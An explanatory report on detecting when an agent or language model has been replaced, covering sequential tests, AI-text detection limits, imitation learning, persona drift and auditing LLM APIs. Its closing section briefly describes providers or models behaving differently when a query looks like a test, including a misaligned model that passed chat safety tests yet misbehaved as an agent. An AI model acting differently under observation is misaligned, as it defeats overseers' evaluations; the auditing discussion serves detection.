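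At 0.050 nats per message, 62 messages from the substitute add about 3.1 nats on average, or a likelihood ratio of about 22. The standard deviation of the total is about 2.5 nats, so chance still matters a great deal. With even prior odds, the best possible accuracy rises as follows:

| Messages | Time at 20 a month | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 57.5% |
| 10 | Two weeks | 69% |
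| 20 | One month | 76% |
| 62 | Three months | 89% |
| 100 | Five months | 94% |
| 200 | Ten months | 99% |

### Fixing the number of messages in advance

A client who wants to limit false accusations can first choose the false-alarm rate and the power, then calculate how many messages she needs. Suppose she wants 5% false alarms and 80% power and is looking only for an increase in questions. Over $n$ messages, the adviser's share of questions has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 / n), or 0.458/√n. The substitute's has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.497/√n.

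On a normal curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 80% lies above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The client's threshold has to be 1.645 of the adviser's standard deviations above 0.30 and 0.842 of the substitute's below 0.45. Both conditions hold when these two margins exactly fill the gap of 0.15:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.458 + 0.842 \times 0.497}{0.15}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.172}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 61.1$$

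Rounding up gives 62 messages. The adviser would end about 18.6 of them with a question, and the threshold is 24.5, so the client raises the alarm at 25 or more. Because she can count only whole messages, the exact false-alarm rate is 5.4% and the power is 81%. If she doesn't know whether a substitute would ask more questions or fewer, she has to watch for both, which takes 78 messages.

She judges the 62 messages together instead of accusing the firm at the first one a detector flags. This matters because the detector's rare errors accumulate, just as the adviser's out-of-character replies do. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that the chance of a false accusation approaches certainty as texts keep arriving, unless the detector never misjudges a human text.

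### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A client who has seen seven questions in a row has little reason to wait for the other 55 messages. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for stopping early without losing control of the errors, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out in full. The client keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and stops when it crosses either of two lines. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the chance of missing a substitute, the lines are

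$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 2.77 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.95} = -1.56$$

The client concludes that the substitute is writing if the messages reach the upper line, and that the adviser is writing if they reach the lower one. The upper line corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, which means the substitute is about 16 times as likely as the adviser to produce any series of messages that reaches it. Since the substitute reaches it 80% of the time, the adviser reaches it about 80 / 16 = 5% of the time. Seven questions in a row are enough to reach the upper line, and seven messages in a row without a question are enough to reach the lower one.

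The test's average length is its average final total divided by the average evidence per message. If the substitute is writing, the total ends at 2.77 in 80% of cases and at −1.56 in the rest, so the average is 1.91 nats. At 0.050 nats per message, that takes about 38 messages. If the adviser is writing, the average is −1.34 nats, which takes about 28 messages at 0.047 nats each. The true averages are slightly higher because the total usually lands a little beyond the line, but both are still well below 62. An unlucky series can run longer than 62 messages. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever agent is writing.

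The calculation assumes that the same agent wrote every message in the test. A client who wants to detect a change at an unknown date needs an alarm that can run indefinitely, which requires different thresholds.

### Habits that one agent never shows

Total variation distance determines the best accuracy the client can get from one message, but not how many messages the client needs. Suppose the adviser never uses emoji and the substitute uses one in 15% of messages. The distance is again 0.15, but a single emoji now proves that the adviser did not write the message. The chance of seeing at least one emoji in ten messages from the substitute is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%, so the client gets the same power as before from ten messages instead of 62, with no false alarms. The KL divergence of the substitute from the adviser is infinite here.

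If instead the adviser uses emoji in 15% of messages and the substitute never does, the client has to infer a replacement from the lack of emoji. Each message without one multiplies the odds of a replacement by only 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18. If she starts with a 10% suspicion, she needs 14 such messages in a row before a replacement becomes the more likely explanation. If she starts with 1%, she needs 29. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) use a similar pair of distributions to show that the number of samples needed can depend on which of the two is improbable at the outset, an effect that a standard large-sample approximation misses.

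For small distances, the number of messages needed is therefore between the order of 1/TV and 1/TV². The question habit takes near 1/TV², as do most differences of degree. A habit that the adviser has never shown is more useful because detecting it takes closer to 1/TV messages, provided that the client has read enough of the adviser's messages to be sure the habit is new.

### Several habits at once

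If habits are independent, their KL divergences add. Suppose the adviser also opens 30% of her messages with the client's first name, and the substitute does so in 45%. Together, the two habits give 0.100 nats per message, so the client needs about 31 messages instead of 62.

But habits often go together. In the extreme case, both agents use the client's name in exactly those messages that end with a question, so the second habit adds no information. If the client still treats the two habits as independent, she counts 31 messages as 62 observations and raises the alarm when she has counted 25 names and questions. She reaches that total once 13 messages end with a question. The adviser writes at least that many 11% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is twice the roughly 5% that the client expects.

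The remedy is to measure how often the habits occur together. This can reveal even a substitute that matches the frequency of each habit exactly. If the adviser asks a question and uses the name in the same 30% of messages, but the substitute does each independently in 30%, then 42% of the substitute's messages have one habit without the other. The adviser never writes such a message, so the total variation distance is 0.42, even though each habit is equally common in both agents. Estimating these frequencies is difficult because ten yes-or-no habits can occur in 1,024 combinations, and the client has only about 720 old messages.

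Messages can also depend on one another. The adviser may ask several questions in a row while sorting out a pension transfer, then none for a week. If messages come in exchanges of four and the correlation between messages in the same exchange is 0.2, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the client needs about 100 messages instead of 62. Chakraborty and colleagues show more generally that when texts fall into independent groups, with dependence inside each group, detection remains possible but requires more texts as the groups grow and the dependence strengthens.

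If the messages did not fall into separate groups and every pair had a correlation of 0.2, for instance because the adviser was under pressure for the whole period, no number of them would give more information than five independent messages.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that the client knows the adviser's rate is 30%. In practice she has to estimate it from old messages, and a small baseline gives only a rough estimate. With 40 messages, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, which is nearly half the gap she wants to detect.

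She then has to compare two samples, each with its own error. If the baseline and the new sample are the same size, the calculation for 5% false alarms and 80% power becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.625} + 0.842\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55}}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 128$$

where 0.375 is the average of the two rates. She needs 128 old messages and 128 new ones. A larger baseline reduces the number of new messages, but never below 62.

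| Old messages in the baseline | New messages for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40 (two months) | Out of reach |
| 128 | 128 |
| 240 (one year) | 86 |
| 720 (three years) | 68 |
| Adviser's rate known exactly | 62 |

If the client has only 40 old messages, the test's power levels off at roughly 60% however long she waits, because new messages don't improve her estimate of the original adviser's rate. The test has almost as much power for a client who kept all three years of messages as for one who knows that rate exactly.

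An auditor may have baseline samples from both the original and a suspected substitute, and want to know which one a service is using. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) finds that the auditor needs fewer new outputs when the baselines are larger. The test can work even when the baselines are too small to estimate the two distributions accurately, as long as the number of new outputs is well above 1/TV². In the adviser's case, 1/TV² is about 44. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023) found the same trade-off with current algorithms on real data.

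The number of new outputs needed also grows with the number of possible outputs. *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers agents with $k$ possible outputs and a baseline that is large for one agent and small for the other. An auditor who ignores the smaller baseline, or cuts the larger one down to match it, needs on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ new outputs. That is manageable for a few habits, but there are too many possible messages to compare two advisers message by message, so the client has to reduce messages to a few features before counting.

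### The dispute over detecting AI text

In 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland drew apparently opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that reliable detection becomes harder as language models improve. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random machine text than to a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For any detector,

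$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is below 0.2, no detector can reach an AUROC of 0.7. A school that wants to catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing at most 1% of honest students needs a distance of at least 0.89. The theorem holds for any two distributions, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that one may be a single person's writing and the other the output of a model trained to imitate it, as in the adviser's case.

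The theorem is not in doubt, but the conclusion also requires the distance to shrink as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two pieces of evidence. On artificial data simple enough to calculate the exact distance, larger networks came closer to the original. Among four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the larger versions were closer to human-written web text. To make the GPT-2 comparison feasible, they sorted the model's tokens into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. This grouping can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances may be much larger and may not have followed the same trend.

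*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and argues that the purpose of training is to minimise the difference between model and human writing, so detection becomes impossible in the limit. But we can infer little about any particular model from that limit. Chakraborty and colleagues also observe that developers often want a model to write differently from people, for example to help someone with moderate English write better.

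Their main reply is that a detector can often examine many texts. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, so the relevant distance is between whole collections of posts. If the distance for one text is $\delta$, there is some set that a text from the machine falls in with probability $p + \delta$ and a text from the human with probability $p$. In their proof, the detector counts how many of $n$ texts fall in this set and compares the share with the halfway point, $p + \delta/2$. The probability of each kind of error is at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, for any $\delta$ above zero.

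For the question habit, this bound guarantees an error rate below 11% after 200 messages, but the actual rate is about 1.4%.

Chakraborty and colleagues wrongly claim that the best detector reaches Sadasivan's upper limit for any two distributions. In the adviser's example, the limit is 0.64, but the best AUROC from the question habit is 0.575. The error matters little, because the best AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, which also approaches 1 as texts accumulate.

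Their experiments also found that detection improved with more text, though one improvement looks too large. When a simple classifier judged two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Combining two independent scores that each have an AUROC of 0.73 would normally give about 0.81, so the extra passage probably wasn't the only cause. With OpenAI's detectors and a commercial one, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text grew longer. Paraphrasing the machine's text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

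Both results can hold because Sadasivan and colleagues fix the amount of text and let the distance shrink, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues fix the distance and let the amount of text grow. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes the first result as too pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. However, Sadasivan's formula also applies to a collection of 200 messages, as long as the distance is measured between whole collections rather than single messages.

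A teacher with one essay, or a client with one strange reply, can't draw more samples of the same event, so the limit on one output applies. Detectors of single texts fall short of that theoretical limit. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews these detectors, reports false alarms on writing in less common varieties of a language, and notes that OpenAI withdrew its own detector for low accuracy.

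Chakraborty's result applies in a long relationship, but it doesn't guarantee that the client will get an answer within their lifetime. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of messages needed to tell two agents apart roughly quadruples each time the difference between them halves.

| Substitute's rate of questions | Messages needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62 | Three months |
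| 37.5% | 240 | One year |
| 31.5% | 5,824 | 24 years |

A substitute that writes only some of the messages shrinks the difference in the same way. Detection in the last row is possible in theory, but it would take 24 years, and the adviser's own habits would probably change by more than 1.5 percentage points in that time. Thirty clients who pooled their messages could collect enough in ten months, if she treats them all alike.

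## How closely a learned substitute can follow the person it copies

The number of messages a client needs to detect a substitute depends on how closely it copies the adviser, and current substitutes copy some traits better than others. Language models that work from long interviews reproduce many of a person's opinions, but they predict choices with real money at stake no better than an average would. Models usually fail to reproduce a person's style from only a few writing samples, and they tend to drift from an assigned character as a conversation goes on. According to the theory of imitation, this is partly because a program learns only from the situations its demonstrator happened to meet.

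### Why small errors grow

Imitation learning begins with a record of situations and what the demonstrator did in each. For the adviser, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is her next message. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, treating the recorded actions as the right answers. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) describes this as a reduction to ordinary prediction.

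*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that once the program acts for itself, even a small mistake can take it into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. There it makes a larger mistake and moves further from its training data. Suppose the substitute answers a question about early retirement as if it were about the state pension, and the client sends back a puzzled correction. The adviser seldom received such messages, so her old replies give little guidance on how she would handle one.

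Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. If a program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per action in the situations the demonstrator would meet, its expected errors over $T$ actions can grow to the order of $T^2\varepsilon$. If errors had no effect on later situations, the figure would be $T\varepsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. Suppose the program makes its first error at action $t$ and gets everything wrong from then on. The chance of this is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and the cost is $T-t+1$ wrong actions, so the expected total is

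$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

With an error rate of 1% per reply, the totals are as follows:

| Replies in the conversation | Wrong replies if errors stay separate | Wrong replies if the program never recovers | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to the order of $T\varepsilon$ if the program can recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without some such assumption, no method, even one that consults the demonstrator during training, can avoid growth with $T^2$ in the worst case.

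Conversations probably fall well short of the worst case, because the client helps the program recover. When she rephrases her question after a strange answer, she brings the exchange back to something the adviser's old messages cover. Even so, the program's opening replies are likely to be its best, and differences are more likely to appear late in a long exchange or after an unusual message.

### An imitator that asks the demonstrator

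The guarantees so far apply to tasks that restart, such as a game that a program can play again from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues point out that a relationship with a client cannot restart, and give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential customers. Their imitator therefore keeps learning from the demonstrator while it works. Applied to the adviser, it would go through four steps:

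1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the adviser. Each model gives a probability to every reply she might write in any situation, and has a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the adviser writes a reply herself, the program multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that reply. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Replies that the program wrote don't count as evidence about her.
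3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $\alpha = 0.1$, it keeps two models. The weight 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9, but 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98.
4. It gives each possible reply the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over the program asks the adviser to reply.

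Suppose the two remaining models differ on how often the adviser ends a message with a question. The first assigns a probability of 0.7 to a message without a question and 0.3 to a message with one, while the second assigns 0.5 to each. The program uses the lower probability for each kind of message, so it writes one without a question 50% of the time and one with a question 30% of the time. It asks the adviser in the remaining 20% of cases. With two models, the chance of asking equals the total variation distance between their predictions for the next reply, so the program asks more often when those predictions differ more.

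If the first model is the true one, the client receives a question at the end of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 36% of messages instead of 30%. She would need about 370 messages to detect this difference. But the adviser's own answers gradually add evidence for the true model, and after roughly 20 of them, or 100 messages in all, they usually rule out the second model. The program would therefore probably stop differing from the adviser long before the client could detect the difference.

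In the restaurant example, the program started with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, it queried the employee 487 times on average. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of those steps, so she chose about 4% of the recommended restaurants. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees depend on the true model staying among those the program keeps. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's initial weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 0.6$, the probability is at least 83%. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the program less likely to drop the true model, but the program also keeps wrong models for longer and so queries the person more often.

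As long as the true model stays in the set, the program's own choices converge on the demonstrator's, and it asks less and less often. The KL divergence between the imitator's whole history and the demonstrator's grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps. The average evidence per message therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas the question habit supplied a steady 0.050 nats. By the main theorem, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, such as a client's financial ruin, remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

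These bounds are very loose. For $k$ possible actions, the theorem on asking limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to

$$\frac{k}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

In the two-model example this comes to 104,000, which would allow the program to ask with probability 0.2 for 13 million messages instead of about 100. The bound on rare events contains the same large factor and falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. The theorems show that such an imitator is possible in a world that never restarts, but they don't give a useful estimate of how soon it would resemble a real adviser.

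They also rest on three assumptions. The list of candidate models has to include the true one, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a real person. Whoever sets $\alpha$ has to estimate the true model's initial weight. The results on KL divergence and rare events also require the client and the adviser to react to a reply in the same way whoever wrote it. A client who discovers the substitute and starts to test it breaks this assumption.

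The probability that the program consults the adviser measures how much it has yet to learn about her. It is high when models that fit her past replies give different predictions for her next one, and low when their predictions agree, even if she is unpredictable. If she replies with a question half the time and every model gives that a probability of 0.5, the program has no reason to consult her. An operator who logged this probability would see it rise when a conversation reached a subject on which her old messages give little guidance. The signal fails if all the candidate models are wrong in the same way. The program also needs the adviser to be available, and a firm that has dismissed her has nobody to ask. The language-model copies in the experiments below have no such mechanism and answer even when the record doesn't support an answer.

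### Simulations of a thousand interviewees

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then took surveys, played games for money and, two weeks later, answered the same questions again. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each of a person's answers from their interview and their other survey answers.

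The second round of answers gives the noise floor, the variation between outputs when nothing about the agent has changed. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. The last column below gives the number of old questions someone would have to ask again to tell each substitute from the person, with 5% false alarms and 80% power. It uses the method for fixing a sample size in advance, counts only how many answers match, and treats the answers as independent.

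| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers | Repeated questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 29 |
| Claude with demographic facts only (age, gender, race, ideology and party) | 60.4% | 32 |
| Claude with interview and survey | 72.8% | 241 |
| Smaller model that researchers trained further for the task | 75.2% | 572 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

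The better copies are therefore hard to expose with this kind of question. The smaller model had an advantage because its training data included other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on.

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the copies were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers, not that they were right 85% of the time. By that measure, copies based on both the interview and the survey now score 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%.

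A copy can be nearly as accurate without the full interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript, the accuracy of copies built from the interview alone fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but not the person's phrasing, accuracy was 68.7%. Most of the interview's benefit must therefore come from the facts it contains.

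In the games for money, copies given the interview and survey predicted people's choices no better than copies given only the demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they chose a second time. A copy of the adviser could likewise repeat her opinions about risk accurately and still recommend different funds than she would.

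### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a model of one particular person. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared person and twin in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for the model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

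The twins did better at ranking people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' answers averaged 0.20 across outcomes, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. Twins can be equally accurate but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

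The twins also answered more like the model with no personal information than like the people they represented. Their answers varied less than the participants' did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge, which real people lack. Changing the model, even to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did not produce a strong correlation; the best configuration reached 0.23.

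Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model and got the opposite result for their best copies, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. Copies given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic model 75% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but the difference in questions probably explains more. Peng's team deliberately used new material. Park's team removed questions that overlapped with the interview, yet by their own estimate the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The two studies agree where the situations were least like the record, since Park's copies did no better than an average in the games.

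This suggests that a model trained on the adviser's messages would be most convincing about fees and transfers, which fill those messages, and least convincing about subjects she has her own views on but rarely discussed in the chat.

### Matching a population and matching a person

A model can reproduce the overall distribution of a population's answers without using any information about its members. Suppose half of a firm's clients prefer bonds and half prefer shares. A program that picks bonds or shares at random for each client gets the overall split right, with a total variation distance near zero, but gives the wrong answer for about half of the clients.

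*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports impressive results on the easier task of predicting how answers are distributed across a population. Its system used no interviews or individual records. On survey questions it had not seen, its predicted distributions differed from the real ones by an average of 0.045 in total variation distance. This result gives no evidence that the system could stand in for any one respondent.

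A low average error can be misleading because most people are near the average on most traits. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's questionnaire responses from what that person had written. Many models had low errors because their predictions stayed close to typical scores, so errors have to be checked separately for people with unusually high or low scores.

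A firm that replaced all its advisers with one model could wrongly conclude that the model copied them well. If the model's replies matched the advisers' combined replies in average length and share of questions, comparing those figures would show no change, even if the model behaved differently from each client's own adviser.

### Imitating how someone writes

A client sees an agent's writing style as well as the agent's opinions. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could copy the style of 400 ordinary authors. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write that text. They then judged the results using programs trained to recognise authors. These programs were 88 to 91% accurate at telling whether two genuine texts had the same author. The models came closer in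 news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts, where writing is less formal. More samples helped little, and the imitations remained easy to detect as AI-written.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six newer models could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles. They represented the style of each review as a list of numbers and measured the distance between lists. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people 0.37, so the researchers counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.26 of the original. Most models had difficulty meeting this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. Such a substitute might pass a style test but still be detectable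 because it repeats old messages.

The reviewers with the most consistent styles were the easiest to imitate. So although consistency makes a given difference from the adviser's habits easier to detect, it also helps a substitute learn those habits.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini found that established authorship tests still caught GPT-4o when it was told to imitate someone. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with openly available models fooled such tests in up to 78% of cases. All the imitators in Wang's and Gupta's experiments worked from samples in the prompt. A firm with three years of an adviser's messages could instead train a model on them, and would probably get a closer copy.

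### How a persona weakens during a conversation

Many substitutes are general-purpose models given a persona, which is a description of the person to play. The model can drift from its persona as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early measurement from 2024, in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

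In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually went back to answering as they did without a persona. By the last round, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the default ones. The effect was stronger when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked about the character, and it was weaker in larger models. All the conversations fit within the length that the models could process.

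Models still drifted from their assigned personas in 2026. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four language models rated the symptoms in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

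Repeating the whole description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. The best method slowed it by 87%, using another model to find which symptoms had faded and write an instruction about them. That figure may be too high, because the same questionnaire was used to guide the corrections and measure their success. The raters were also the same four models that played the student, and no human checked their ratings. An operator can apparently suppress much of the drift, so a steady character doesn't prove that the original person is still writing.

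Drift also depends on the topic of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activity inside the models and found that they stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing but drifted from it in those about emotional problems or philosophy.

The adviser's client might see less drift than these experiments suggest. Most of their exchanges are short, and if the substitute receives the old chat as context, it can follow the example of the adviser's real messages. In a long exchange, though, a substitute could begin in the adviser's manner, become more like a general assistant, and return to her manner when a new conversation starts. A tired adviser might also change during a long exchange, but she would have no reason to become more like a general assistant.

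Simulated people don't always keep the same character from one conversation to the next. *PICon* (2026) asked them the same basic questions again in a new session. On a scale where 1 is complete consistency, one system averaged 0.92, the commercial service Character.ai 0.55 and another system 0.31. A client could therefore catch some substitutes by asking, in a separate conversation, about a personal detail the adviser would not forget.

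## Recording a baseline and choosing what to measure

Anyone who wants to detect a replacement has to record the genuine agent's outputs, and the inputs that produced them, while that agent is still available. They also have to measure how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed. It helps to choose the signals in advance, because a person who searches new replies for something odd will usually find it, whether or not the agent has been replaced.

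### What to record, and how often to repeat it

A useful record of a language model holds the whole conversation up to each reply, since the reply depends on all of it. It should also include the date and time, the temperature, the system prompt if the auditor can see it, whether the model reasons before answering, and the exact version name. Some version names are only pointers that a provider can move to a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an audit of ChatGPT-5 under such a name, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between two tests two months apart.

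An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between more questions and more repeats of each. Suppose the auditor asks $m$ questions $k$ times each, both before and after a possible change, and scores every reply 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of repeated scores on one question, and $\sigma_\Delta$ the standard deviation, across questions, of the effect of the change. The variance of the estimated average change is then

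$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

With $\sigma_w = 0.4$, $\sigma_\Delta = 0.2$ and 600 replies in each round, the standard error is as follows:

| Questions | Repeats of each | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 120 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 8.5 |

Asking more questions gives more precision, but measuring how much the answers to a question vary requires asking it more than once. Asking 120 questions five times each is a reasonable compromise. Rewordings of a question don't count as new questions. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two traits, worded each question six ways, and treated the 180 results for each trait as 30 independent observations.

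### Comparing the agent with itself

To measure the noise floor, the auditor takes two separate samples from the unchanged agent and compares them exactly as if one came from a suspected substitute. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference arises by chance. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice to check that a laboratory scale gives the same reading.

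Even an unchanged model's answers can vary substantially. According to Kaplan, researchers who compared versions of OpenAI's models in 2023 found that when they repeated a question to the same version, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer 2.8% of the time and GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time. A customer who found that 7% of GPT-4's answers had changed since last month would therefore have no evidence that the model had been replaced.

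Kaplan also tests the method on "known doses", deliberate changes of known strength, to check whether it can detect a change of a given size. An auditor who finds no change should also report how large a change the method could have missed. In Kaplan's experiments, an AI judge scored the replies, but most of the noise came from the model under test, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

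### Why identical requests return different numbers

Some of the noise comes from the random draw of tokens, but the log probabilities also vary between identical requests before any token is drawn. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to rounding and to the number of other customers using the server.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model adds many numbers for each token. To save time, the server processes several customers' requests together, and the software may group the additions differently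 depending on the number of requests. A customer's log probabilities can therefore change with the load on the server, even when the model hasn't changed.

Even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different texts. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities changes which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ. Thinking Machines asked an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

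Hardware and number formats can also change a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature 0 varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs from the same model on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats.

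An auditor who measures the noise floor in one quiet afternoon will probably underestimate it. The samples should come from different hours and days, so that they include busy periods and the service's usual mix of machines.

### Fixed prompts or ordinary traffic

With a fixed set of test prompts, a change in the replies can't come from a change in the questions. But the replies may not represent what customers receive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognise monitoring queries and keep the old behaviour only for those. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan describes an experiment in which extra safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

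Samples of ordinary traffic show what users get, but the mix of questions changes from week to week, and the samples contain users' private information. An auditor can reduce the effect of the changing mix by grouping conversations by topic and length and comparing only conversations in the same group.

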